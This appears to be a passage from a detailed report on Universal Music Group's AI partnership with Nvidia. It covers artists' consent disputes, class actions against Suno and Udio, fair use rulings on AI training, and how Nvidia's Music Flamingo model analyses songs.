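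Ghosh also imagined streaming services that would "ethically" generate music for a listener when the perfect song does not exist. This was his own idea, and UMG has announced no such plan with Nvidia. But such a service would use the same knowledge of a listener's taste to replace the search for a human artist.

The companies also need someone to offer the technology to listeners. They named no streaming service in their announcement, and a service that adopted Music Flamingo would decide for itself which songs to recommend. It might use the model to promote new artists, or just to keep people listening longer.

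### What each company gains

Nvidia gains access, on undisclosed terms, to the largest record company's catalogue, as well as advice from artists and the use of famous studios. Ramani Duraiswami, one of Music Flamingo's creators, said "the whole music industry got really interested" when the model began to beat others. Nvidia might therefore have found another label to work with, but no other label has as much music.

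Nvidia also gains a more committed user of its hardware, since UMG plans to go well beyond its machine-learning lab's earlier use. The sales themselves can hardly matter to Nvidia. Training Music Flamingo took 128 of its most powerful processors about a month, and even if UMG needed many times as many, the revenue would be tiny for a company of Nvidia's size.

Nvidia probably values UMG more as an example to show other media companies. Grainge suggested this when he wrote that companies like Nvidia were "prioritizing partnerships with UMG in their media sector strategies". The music platform Jamendo has sued Nvidia, so Nvidia presumably also welcomes UMG's praise for its "responsible AI principles".

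Nvidia has also invested in AI music outside the partnership. In September 2025 it backed ElevenLabs, which had launched a music generator the month before and had licences from the publisher Kobalt and from Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels (Music Business Worldwide). Nvidia invested in Suno two months later, so the ElevenLabs investment is weak evidence that it prefers developers who license their music.

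When UMG licensed its music to ElevenLabs in September 2026, it therefore helped a company that Nvidia partly owned. That does not mean the two deals were connected, and neither UMG nor ElevenLabs has suggested they were. Angelo says that, besides earning income, labels hope such deals will make AI less mysterious to fans by letting them play with it.

UMG's reasons for working with Nvidia are clearer. According to Bloomberg Law, record labels want to make money from AI while limiting the danger to their catalogues. If listeners find more of UMG's older or lesser-known songs, UMG earns more from recordings it already has. It also gets help from Nvidia's researchers, who would be expensive for a record company to hire.

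UMG also needed to reassure investors about AI. Grainge complained in March 2026 that much of the investment community "sees only risk" where AI meets media. Complete Music Update (2026) described him as flat and tetchy on recent calls with analysts as UMG's share price plummeted. An alliance with the world's most valuable company gave UMG a good answer to the fear that AI companies would take its business, even if the alliance produced no income for years.

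These motives give both companies a reason to announce a partnership early and describe it favorably, so their actions since January deserve more weight than their statements that month. Their case for the partnership could still be right, because UMG earns more when people listen to its artists, and in most cases the artists do too.

### What the companies had delivered by December 2026

Web and news searches on 6 December 2026, eleven months after the announcement, found no product, attribution tool or published standard from the partnership, and no group of artists in its incubator. The searches did not cover Nvidia's own website, UMG's annual report or UMG's third-quarter call transcript, so they could have missed something small.

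UMG's statements to investors support the same conclusion. In March 2026, Grainge described the partnership in Nvidia's words from January and added only that it would last several years, which he had already told staff. On its second-quarter results call, Universal Music Group (2026) presented several partnerships as putting its "responsible AI strategy" into practice. Grainge named Nvidia once, at the end of that list, and did not report any progress.

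The researchers' accounts don't show any more progress. The University of Maryland described the incubator as something the companies would set up. Ghosh's team was still looking for ways to identify the copyrighted songs that AI songs borrow from, which is close to what Kerris had meant by safeguards that "ensure attribution". In May 2026 Dinh could say only that the model was "one beat closer to reaching your devices".

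Eleven months is not long for a research project, so it would be unfair to call the Nvidia partnership a failure because it has no product. UMG's other AI partners are not much quicker. Spotify plans to launch its covers and remixes tool in the first quarter of 2027, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). ElevenLabs was still developing its platform when it announced its deal with UMG.

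The silence about the incubator is harder to excuse. UMG and Nvidia could choose some artists and announce the terms of their participation without a scientific breakthrough, and they could publish rules for training data long before they finish a model. A group of artists may already be testing tools in private, since musicians often keep unfinished work secret. If so, UMG has missed an easy chance to show that it meant what it said.

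UMG has been much more open about recruiting artists for its remix products. Nash told investors that UMG had discussed them with thousands of artists and estates, and that "a significant percentage" of those conversations had led to signed opt-in agreements, though he gave no number. Grainge said he met 20 to 25 people every week to work on recruiting more artists. Spotify's tool needs well-known artists before it can launch, so UMG has a commercial reason to ask them. Neither company has said that extending Music Flamingo requires any artist's agreement.

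## Why musicians and independent companies doubt such deals

The main organisations that represent musicians and independent labels do not appear to have commented publicly on UMG's partnership with Nvidia, but they have criticised how record companies make AI deals in general, especially UMG's settlement with Udio. They argue that a label's agreement to a deal does not mean the artist has agreed, that artists cannot check confidential terms, and that nobody can enforce a public promise. Independent musicians add that they have little leverage when very large companies bargain with each other.

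Criticism of the Nvidia deal itself came from the press and was mild. The Verge's *Universal Music signs a new AI deal with Nvidia* (2026) called details of how UMG would use Music Flamingo "scarce" and the plans for music-making tools "vague", but did not accuse either company of mistreating artists. The artists' organisations may have stayed quiet because UMG and Nvidia announced no licence for them to object to.

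### Whether a label can agree for its artists

On 22 June 2026, 31 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter to the music industry. The signatories included the Music Artists Coalition, a US group founded by Irving Azoff, and The Ivors Academy, which represents British songwriters. Music Business Worldwide published the full text in *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse*. The organisations complained that major labels and publishers were writing to tell artists they would be opted into AI uses by default, and were making AI clauses a standard condition of new contracts. They want artists to be able to refuse without penalty and to know how to withdraw later.

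Annabella Coldrick, who runs the UK's Music Managers Forum, said managers had supported the labels' demand that AI companies ask permission and now wanted "the same courtesy" from the labels. Her point about consistency is fair, but she went too far in adding, "These rights are not yours to sell", since labels usually control the masters. The letter makes a narrower claim, that artists still hold "many of the rights at stake", including rights over their image and personality.

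GramArt, a Norwegian artists' organisation, argued in a statement that older contracts do not clearly allow AI uses. Its evidence is that UMG was asking performers for new AI permissions after it had already made deals with Udio and Spotify. The inference is plausible, though companies also ask for explicit permission to remove doubt about rights they believe they have.

The major labels ask artists for consent to some uses, such as the voice clones and remixes covered by Grainge's pledge, but not to training, according to Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026). But Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the non-profit Fairly Trained, wrote that under UMG's deal with Udio "artists' and songwriters' permission will be sought", as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff* reported. Both accounts could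 be right if UMG asks artists before fans can remix their songs but not before Udio trains on them.

The labels replied to the June letter through IFPI, their international trade body. IFPI said its members had sued infringers and developed licences that return money to artists, and that "we are strongest when united as a music community". This argument has some merit. UMG could win the limit on Udio's downloads because it controlled so much music, and no single singer could have done that. If many artists opted out, UMG would have less to bargain with.

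However, a company can bargain collectively and still ask its artists first. In August 2026, BMG licensed both recordings and compositions to Suno on an opt-in basis, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno*. BMG also settled Suno's past use of its catalogue without having sued. UMG has far more artists to ask, but it is already asking thousands of them about remix products. Asking would be much harder for old recordings, whose performers may have died or lost touch with the label.

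The Music Artists Coalition has raised another problem that an opt-in rule would have to solve, which is that songwriters who share a song may disagree about AI training. Requiring all of them to consent would let one writer deny the others the income, while requiring only one to consent would allow training even if the others refused.

### Terms that artists cannot check

The day after UMG settled with Udio, the Music Artists Coalition asked what percentage of the revenue would go to artists, labels and AI companies. It also asked whether UMG would pay artists their share of the settlement or set it against their "unrecouped balances", the advances that a label has paid an artist and not yet earned back. If a singer has an unrecouped balance of $100,000 and the label credits her with $2,000 of AI income, her balance falls to $98,000 but she receives no cash.

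Manatt, a law firm whose partner Jordan Bromley sits on the coalition's board, also asked how artists could audit the payments and whether they would learn how often an AI platform used their work. Bromley was "cautiously optimistic" about the Udio deal. Music Creators North America, which represents songwriters, was warier. It refused to accept assurances about opt-in until it had seen the whole deal in writing, according to Complete Music Update's *North American songwriter groups join call for transparency and creator consent*.

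The Council of Music Makers consists of five UK organisations representing artists, songwriters, musicians, producers and managers. Its *Action Required* demanded a fair share of all AI income, including lump sums, legal settlements and equity. These sources matter because a label could share subscription royalties generously and still keep a large one-off payment, or shares in an AI company that later became valuable.

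Labels have a good reason to keep their prices secret. UMG is negotiating with many AI companies, and if it published what one had paid, the others might refuse to pay more. But UMG could tell artists what percentage they will receive without revealing the total, or let an independent auditor check the accounts in confidence. IFPI offered neither in its reply to the June letter. Artists also do not know whether the Nvidia partnership involves any money to share.

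### Promises that nobody can enforce

UMG said its Udio deal demonstrated "our commitment to do what's right by our artists and songwriters". The Council of Music Makers quoted this and called for an end to "misleading rhetoric" and "deceitful buzzwords". UMG and Nvidia were similarly broad in January when they announced "shared objectives". An artist would struggle to sue over such a statement, because a press release is not normally a contract with the people it mentions. UMG and Nvidia may have accepted firmer duties in their own contract, but usually only they could enforce them.

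The labels can point to their conduct instead. UMG, for example, is still suing Suno while Warner prepares to earn money from the company. This is reasonable evidence that UMG means some of what it says, although the label may also be holding out for a better price.

The organisations behind the June letter also see some value in public promises, and asked every company making AI music deals to commit to "No default opt-ins" and "No forced AI clauses". An artist could prove that a label had broken the first promise by producing a single letter from the label. It would be much harder to show that UMG or Nvidia had failed to advance "human music creation".

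### What "Say No to Suno" opposed

Seven artists and representatives published an open letter called "Say No to Suno" on 23 February 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No to Suno’ campaign*. They included Ron Gubitz, who runs the Music Artists Coalition; Helienne Lindvall, president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance; and the musician David Lowery. They accused Suno of building its business on music taken without permission and of flooding streaming services with AI slop.

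The signatories support licensed AI music in principle. In The Trichordist's *Say No to Suno*, they welcomed "responsible AI" that pays artists and does not allow the mass distribution of slop. When Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, criticised "walled gardens", they replied that closed systems such as Spotify had rescued the industry from piracy, even if many creators still earn too little from them. Their conditions fit UMG's agreement with Udio better than Warner's looser one with Suno, but they did not endorse any label's deal by name or mention that Warner had licensed Suno three months earlier.

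Gubitz does not always side with the labels either. He had said of the Udio deal that participation without fair compensation "isn't partnership; it's just permission", and his coalition later signed the June letter.

The signatories said that people use Suno to make seven million tracks a day. If that and Grainge's figure of 90,000 AI tracks reaching streaming services each day are both roughly right, at most about 1% of the tracks made with Suno could end up there. Most Suno users seem to be making songs for themselves, but human musicians still have a great many AI tracks to compete with.

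### Independent companies and UMG's size

IMPALA, which represents independent music companies in Europe, has warned about UMG's power for reasons unrelated to AI. When UMG planned to buy Downtown, a company that provides distribution and royalty services to independents, an open letter on IMPALA's website said that UMG already controlled over 40% of Europe's recorded music market. IMPALA's chair, Dario Draštata, argued in IMPALA's *Music lovers and artists will suffer* that independents "should not depend on their competitors for access". But IMPALA also praised a joint AI licensing project with Spotify as an example of good collaboration, so it does not oppose such deals in principle.

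The Nvidia partnership could create the kind of dependence that worries Draštata. If streaming services adopted a version of Music Flamingo that worked best on UMG's catalogue, they might recommend UMG's songs more accurately than those of smaller labels. UMG and Nvidia have not said whether other labels could add their music or use the extended model.

Independent labels can also bargain together through Merlin, which has its own partnership with Udio. Musicians who belong to no such group benefit less, and some of them have gone to court.

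### The proposed class actions

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The cases below are still "proposed" class actions because no judge is reported to have approved a class.

Tony Justice, a country singer who works full-time as a truck driver, sued Suno and Udio in June 2025. The major labels could sue only over music they controlled, and Justice said in his complaint against Suno (Law360, 2025) that independent artists had been left "without a seat at the table". He wants to represent independent artists, songwriters and producers whose work has appeared on streaming services since January 2021. At least 1,300 people had become involved in the two cases by July 2026, according to *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training* (Boisvert, 2026).

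In August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor allowed Justice to pursue claims that Suno copied songs, produced imitations of them and bypassed YouTube's technical protections. Justice gave about 100 examples of Suno songs that resembled other people's, but none that resembled his own. Saylor found it plausible that Suno had imitated Justice's music too, but said that whether Justice could prove it was "a question for another day". A New York court had dismissed the equivalent claim against Udio in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

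The majors' lawsuits have helped independents in at least one way. On the YouTube claim, Judge Saylor adopted the reasoning from UMG's case against Suno, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) explains.

David Woulard, a songwriter and Chicago firefighter, leads another group of independent musicians. They sued Suno and Udio in October 2025 and later sued Google, alleging that it used 44 million clips to build its Lyria 3 music generator, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026). Udio argued that the Illinois court had no authority over it, according to Law360's *Woulard et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*. Google (2026) also asked for dismissal.

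| Case | Filed | Latest reported step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice against Suno | June 2025 | Judge let three of four claims proceed in August 2026 | Music Business Worldwide |
| Justice against Udio | June 2025 | Judge let the claim about bypassing technical protections proceed in May 2026 | Bloomberg Law |
| Woulard and others against Suno | October 2025 | Musicians filed their complaint | Music Business Worldwide |
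| Woulard and others against Udio | October 2025 | Udio asked for dismissal in April 2026 | Law360 |
| Woulard and others against Google | March 2026 | Google asked for dismissal in June 2026 | Google |

Jason Isbell's case against Suno is different because it makes no copyright claim. Isbell, Lowery and two other musicians filed it on 31 August 2026, accusing Suno of exploiting their names, identities and voices, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. When someone typed "jason isbell" into Suno, it produced an Americana song with what the plaintiffs call his "country twang". Suno says it blocks artists' names as prompts and does not use them to label its training data. Both sides could be partly right if the filter sometimes fails and Suno's software connects Isbell with Americana through ordinary text about him.

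Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). The musicians then amended their complaint and added 16 plaintiffs, including The Chicks (Costa, 2026, *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno*). By 30 November, the judge had refused to dismiss the case (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). The denial may not be a ruling on free speech, since judges often deny such requests simply because a new complaint has replaced the old one.

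Isbell and the other plaintiffs also argue that a label's right to license a recording does not include the right to license the performer's identity. If they win on that point, AI companies may need a performer's consent even when they have a licence from the label. The plaintiffs further claim that Suno broke an Illinois privacy law by storing "voiceprints", measurements such as pitch and breathing that could identify a singer. This claim concerns how Suno analysed recordings, so it could matter to developers whose models never generate a song. The plaintiffs have not made this claim about Music Flamingo, and describing a voice as "bright and breathy" is very different from storing data that identifies the singer.

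## The argument that training needs no licence

Suno, the AI music company that UMG is suing, says a developer doesn't need permission to train a model on a song. Most criticism of AI music deals assumes that it does. If Suno is right, a developer would take a training licence from UMG only as a courtesy or to buy access, and the promise to "respect copyright" does not oblige Nvidia to take one.

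Suno set out its defence in October 2026, when it answered the second lawsuit from UMG and Sony. It admitted that it built its models by having a program derive statistical insights from millions of recordings. According to PayAuthors, Suno argued that any copying happened in a "back-end" process that the public never sees and served to make a new product. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, had made the point more simply in 2024 by comparing the model to a kid who listens to a lot of rock and then writes rock songs.

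The comparison between AI training and human learning has some force. Copyright protects particular songs and recordings, not musical forms such as the twelve-bar blues, and a guitarist who learns from a thousand records owes their owners nothing. But the guitarist can learn without making copies, whereas Suno had to copy each recording before training began. Copying a recording normally requires permission, so Suno has to show that its copying was fair use.

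### The four factors applied to music

The law firm Klehr's *In a first of its kind ruling a Delaware federal court rejects* lists the four factors that US judges weigh in deciding fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's value or market. In the case it discusses, the judge gave the most weight to the market effect, followed by the purpose.

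The purpose factor favours a "transformative" use, one that does something different from the original. Suno can say that its model makes new songs on request, which no recording does. The labels can answer that people play those songs for the same reasons they play records. The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, leaned towards the labels in a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. It thought that training on recordings to generate more recordings was modestly transformative at best, and contrasted this with training a model to remove unwanted distortion from recordings. Commercial use also counts against a developer, and investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026.

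Songs are creative works, which copyright protects more strongly than factual ones. The second fair use factor therefore counts against anyone who trains on music without permission, though it rarely decides a case.

Developers usually copy whole works, but judges can excuse this if the purpose requires it. Anthropic and the music publishers suing it over lyrics disagree about whether it needed to copy them. Anthropic says it trained Claude on the lyrics along with a vast amount of other copyrighted material, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The publishers replied that if Anthropic has no particular need for their lyrics, it has no good excuse for copying them (PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026)). This reply would not work well against Suno or Nvidia, because a music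 model needs music.

The hardest disagreement is about harm to the market. If a model reproduces a song, people may play the copy instead of the original, and everyone accepts that as harm. The labels also complain of "market dilution", in which large numbers of AI songs take listeners and money from human music even if none of them copies a particular record. For example, a café might cancel a paid service that plays 1980s pop and use Suno tracks in the same style. The owners of 1980s pop would lose their share of the fee, although none of the new tracks copied their songs. According to PayAuthors, Suno says the older of its two cases with UMG and Sony may settle whether dilution counts as harm.

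It is also circular to count lost licence fees as a harm to the labels, because a developer owes a fee only if training is not fair use. Judge Eumi Lee raised this problem in March 2025, when she rejected the publishers' claim that Anthropic was irreparably harming their licensing market. According to Brittain (2025), she said they were asking her to "define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" while fair use remained unsettled. UMG's later deals show that such a market exists, but Udio bought its licence while facing a lawsuit, so its payment is poor evidence that the law required a licence.

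### The right to imitate a recording

Under an unusual rule in section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the owner of a master can stop people from copying the recorded sounds but not from recording new sounds that imitate them. A studio band could match the drums, guitar tone and vocal style of a UMG hit so closely that few listeners noticed the difference, and UMG would have no claim as owner of the master.

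The rule does not cover compositions, so the band would still need a licence if it played the same song. The singer it imitated might also sue under state laws that protect a person's identity. The owners of Elvis Presley's rights have sued Suno under such laws.

Section 114(b) helps Suno because an AI song normally consists of new audio, even if it sounds familiar. UMG and Sony seem to have written their complaint with this in mind. They do not currently allege that Suno's songs infringe their copyrights, unless the evidence shows that the songs "directly or indirectly recapture portions" of their recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. Their case is mainly about the copies Suno made for training and how it obtained them.

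Section 114(b) covers the imitation of a recording but not the copies someone makes in order to produce it. The studio band, for example, may imitate a record but isn't thereby entitled to a pirated copy. Suno can argue that copying recordings to produce lawful imitations should be lawful too, but this goes further than the section allows.

Section 114(b) is a bigger obstacle to the labels' dilution argument. If a thousand studio bands could lawfully fill streaming services with soundalikes, it seems odd to count the same competition as harm when Suno causes it. The labels can reply that no number of bands could make seven million tracks a day, and that Suno can do so only because it first copied the labels' recordings. This reply seems reasonable, but US judges have hardly tested the theory of harm it depends on. Songwriters and publishers are in a better position because an imitation that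 takes their melody can infringe the composition.

### What judges have decided about training

Two California judges ruled on training AI models with books in the same week of June 2025, and both found it highly transformative. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on authors' books was fair use (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025)). The authors had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books, and Alsup said infringing output would have made it a different case.

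Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, mainly because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. However, he warned that copying books without permission is hard to justify when the copies are used to build a lucrative tool that could produce an endless stream of competing works (Barceló, 2026, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*).

Chhabria's warning helps the labels, since a Suno song competes with records more directly than a chatbot competes with most books. But Alsup rejected the dilution theory, and an opinion piece in the National Law Review points out that Chhabria's remarks on it do not bind other judges. The Copyright Office thought dilution should count, but admitted this was "uncharted territory".

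On 31 July 2026, a Munich court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against Suno over six compositions including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA had given Suno the lyrics, title and style of each song without describing the music, and Suno produced recognisable versions. This took between four and 176 prompts per song, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026). The court concluded that Suno's models had "memorised" the songs, meaning that they contained the songs in reproducible form, and that Suno infringed copyright by storing them in Germany.

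The same court had ruled for GEMA against OpenAI in November 2025, in a case about song lyrics in ChatGPT that is now under appeal. European law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, meaning analysis by computer. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, the judges held that this exception covers the copies needed for analysis but does not let a developer keep whole works inside a model.

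Because Suno had trained its models in the United States, the Munich judges also applied US fair use law to the training. They found that all four factors weighed against Suno, and they distinguished Bartz and Kadrey because the plaintiffs there had not shown output that closely resembled their books. American judges need not follow the ruling, and Suno can still appeal. The case concerned compositions, not recordings, as Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* makes clear, so Suno could not rely on the freedom to imitate a recording.

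The number of prompts also matters when assessing harm. Someone who wants to hear "Daddy Cool" is unlikely to enter the same prompt 176 times when the record is on Spotify. The judges took some account of this when they rejected one of GEMA's claims because users could not reliably get some of the songs on demand.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to rule on AI training. It held that the defunct start-up Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of 2,243 headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Ross had used them to train a competing legal research tool. The judges called it an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*).

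The Third Circuit also stressed that the case was not about generative AI, though copyright lawyers expect arguments based on the ruling to reach other courts almost immediately (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Madigan (2026) sided with rightsholders in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a "disservice to fair use".

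| Factor | Ross, trial court (2025) | Bartz, on training (2025) | Kadrey (2025) | GEMA v. Suno (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Rightsholder | Developer | Developer | Rightsholder |
| Nature of the work | Developer | Rightsholder | Rightsholder | Rightsholder |
| Amount copied | Developer | Developer | Developer | Rightsholder |
| Market | Rightsholder | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence | Rightsholder |

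In all four rulings, the side that won on the purpose of the use also won on its effect on the market, and on fair use overall. Both factors depend heavily on whether the developer's product competes with the copied work. In that respect, a song generator is closer to Ross's legal tool than to Claude, so the labels have a better case against Suno than the authors had against Anthropic. Section 114(b) is the main reason to doubt that the labels will win.

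The next American decision about music could come from Judge Lee. Universal, Concord and ABKCO have asked her to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's output (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). Anthropic says its users, not the company, cause Claude to output any lyrics. Law360 reported that the judge complained at the October hearings that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. This suggests she may treat a word-for-word lyric differently from a new one. In November, a federal judge in California dismissed separate claims over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers amend them (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

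In Massachusetts, Judge Saylor has not yet ruled on fair use in the first case against Suno, but he has said that his decision "will likely resolve the predominant issue" in the case.

### How developers obtain the music

A developer can win the argument about training and still lose over how it got the material. Anthropic spent millions of dollars on printed books, many of them second-hand, then scanned them and threw away the paper. Alsup accepted that, but not Anthropic's library of some seven million books from pirate sites (Music Business Worldwide's *Court rules Anthropic's use of copyrighted books to train AI is fair*). Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and the court approved the deal in July 2026.

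By the same reasoning, a developer could perhaps buy a second-hand CD, copy it and train on it. The developer would have obtained the music lawfully, but UMG would earn nothing from the sale, so the purchase would be a poor substitute for a licence.

Suno took audio from YouTube and told the labels in May 2025 that it had used free software such as YT-DLP to do so. UMG and Sony therefore had Suno's admission more than a year before 404 Media reported on leaked Suno data in July 2026.

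UMG and Sony accuse Suno of violating section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The lock is YouTube's "rolling cipher", which the labels say hides the web address of the media file. Suno argued that the law forbids bypassing locks on access but not on copying, and that anyone can already watch YouTube videos for free.

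In August 2026, Saylor found the labels' claim plausible and allowed it to proceed. He added that it was not yet clear how the software works and that it might reach the audio by authorised means, so the outcome may depend on technical evidence about the cipher. The Munich judges have already decided that Suno broke this law, and they treated the breach as a sign of bad faith when they considered fair use.

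The labels can claim up to $2,500 for each act of bypassing the lock. If Suno bypassed it once per recording, this claim would add at most $1.4 million to the $84 million at stake for infringement in the first case. The claim is still useful to the labels because they might win it even if the training was fair use.

Whatever a developer thinks about fair use, these disputes give it a good reason to work with a label. UMG can supply high-quality recordings directly, and nobody could accuse Nvidia of pirating them. This may be much of what Nvidia gets from the partnership.

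### What Nvidia has argued about books

Nvidia has defended unlicensed training in court. The novelist Abdi Nazemian and other authors sued it in 2024, accusing it of training language models on a collection of pirated books. Nvidia denied infringement and pleaded fair use. It argued that training measures statistical correlations across a vast body of text, and that the plaintiffs do not own facts, ideas or language. Suno has made a similar argument about recordings.

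When the authors first sued over training they had never licensed, Nvidia also said that it respected the rights of all content creators and believed it had complied with copyright law. In January 2026, Nvidia's Richard Kerris promised safeguards that "respect copyright". He might have meant a stricter standard, but the announcement does not commit Nvidia to giving up its defence against the authors.

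UMG believes that unlicensed training is illegal, so the partners appear to disagree about the law. They can still work together, because Nvidia can agree to use UMG's recordings only on terms UMG accepts while denying that the law requires it to. But such an agreement would protect only UMG's music. If Nvidia trained on songs from an independent label, the promise to "respect copyright" would protect that label only as far as Nvidia's own view of fair use allows.

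Nvidia and the authors were due to finish their written arguments on fair use on 23 November 2026, according to a February timetable in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026). The blog warned that schedules had already been extended in most, if not all, of the cases on its list.

### Applying the law to a model that describes music

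Music Flamingo has a stronger claim to fair use than Suno's models do, because it produces descriptions, which serve a different purpose from the songs and do not replace them. An American appeals court allowed something similar in 2015, when it held that Google could scan millions of books without permission so that people could search them and see short extracts. Europe's exception for text and data mining might also fit a model built for analysis better than one that keeps whole songs. But the exception does not apply where rightsholders have reserved their rights, as large music companies generally have.

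Nvidia could not rely only on the fact that Music Flamingo produces text. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026), published before the ruling, noted that Ross's tool was not generative either. Ross lost because it was building a competitor to Westlaw. Some companies sell descriptions of music, such as databases of mood, tempo and genre. If Nvidia had trained on such a database without permission, its owner could make an argument much like Thomson Reuters'. A record label would find that argument harder to make, because it mainly sells the music.

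Lyrics are a more serious problem because websites and streaming services already pay publishers to display them, and a model that transcribes a whole song on request could replace that licensed product. Nvidia could reduce this risk by limiting how many words the model outputs. UMG's permission would not remove the risk for songs that another publisher controls.

Using Music Flamingo's descriptions to train a song generator would also cause indirect harm. It is uncertain whether a judge would count that harm against Nvidia, but it would probably matter whether Nvidia built the generator itself or intended others to build one.

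The labels can still argue that they lose licence fees, but that argument is circular in the same way as before. UMG could point to its AI deals as evidence of a market, but most of the known ones are for making or remixing music. Its argument would be stronger if it could show that companies regularly pay to train models that only describe songs.

A decision in the Suno case would settle some of this, depending on who wins. If Saylor found Suno's training to be fair use, Nvidia's position would be much stronger, because a model that describes songs competes with them less than one that makes them. If the labels won on the grounds that Suno's output dilutes the market for their songs, the ruling would have little bearing on Music Flamingo, which makes no songs. It would matter a great deal for the tools the partners plan to develop in their incubator, if those generate audio. A ruling that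 all unlicensed commercial copying for training is illegal would affect both, but Saylor could rule against Suno without going that far.

A ruling on Nvidia's own conduct would be more direct. The authors' lawsuit could decide whether Nvidia's general defence of training works, but only for books and language models. Jamendo's case against Nvidia is closer because it concerns music. Even then, appeals courts in different parts of the country could disagree, and only the Supreme Court or Congress could settle the question nationally.

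## What Music Flamingo does and what it was trained on

Whether Nvidia needs a fair use defence for Music Flamingo depends on where the model's developers got their recordings. They trained it on two or three million full songs and did not name a record label or other supplier. Outside researchers report that the songs came from YouTube, also the source of the Suno training audio that UMG is suing over. If the researchers are right, Nvidia copied music belonging to many rightsholders, and UMG can give permission only for the music it controls.

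### How the model turns sound into text

The developers built Music Flamingo on an earlier Nvidia model, which Goel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Audio Flamingo 3*. The earlier model has three main parts: an audio encoder that converts sound into lists of numbers, an adaptor that converts those lists into a form a language model can use, and the language model, which writes the answer. The encoder began as Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and the language model is Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

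To process Taylor Swift's "The Fate of Ophelia", for example, the software first reduces the song to a single channel sampled 16,000 times a second, which discards the difference between the left and right channels and all frequencies above 8,000 hertz. It then measures the energy in each of 128 frequency bands every hundredth of a second. The song lasts a little under four minutes, so the encoder processes it in eight chunks of up to 30 seconds. The encoder produces one list of 1,280 numbers for every 40 milliseconds of sound, or between 5,000 and 6,000 lists for the whole song.

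The adaptor, a small neural network, converts these lists into the format the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes the song and the user's written request as one sequence and generates its reply one word or part of a word at a time.

Music also depends on exact timing. Language models usually track order by rotating the numbers that represent each item by an angle that depends on the item's position in the sequence. In Music Flamingo, the angle depends instead on the item's time in the recording. The numbers representing a chord change 80 seconds into a song therefore encode that time, which should help the model identify when a chorus begins or a key changes.

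Ghosh and colleagues published Music Flamingo's full description of Swift's song on the project page. It covers the synthesizers, drums and structure, and gives the key as F major and the chords as mainly F, B♭ and C. Those chords all belong to F major, so the analysis is at least consistent.

The description also praises "stereo-spread synth textures". If Music Flamingo prepares audio the way Audio Flamingo 3 does, it received only one channel and could not have detected stereo. It probably produced the phrase because similar ones are common in descriptions of modern synth-pop. A wrong remark about stereo is harmless, but such guesses will be least accurate for unusual songs, which a discovery tool is supposed to help listeners find.

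### How the researchers trained it

The researchers first trained Audio Flamingo 3 further on speech in many languages and on people talking over each other, so that it could follow singing and duets. They then needed detailed descriptions of songs. Ghosh and colleagues used software to write these in four stages:

1. Existing music models wrote short captions for 30-second segments.
2. Analysis programs estimated the beat, key and chords, and Nvidia's speech recogniser Parakeet transcribed the lyrics.
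3. A language model combined this information into long captions, and wrote questions and answers about the songs.
4. Another AI model checked the text and removed poor examples.

The developers called the resulting dataset MF-Skills. Its captions average about 452 words. According to the project page, "expert annotators" wrote them, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. At that length, the 2.1 million captions listed on the page would contain nearly a billion words, so experts can't have written most of them, though they may have checked a sample.

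The researchers fine-tuned the whole model on MF-Skills and several older music datasets. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal values to make it more likely to produce the correct text for each training example.

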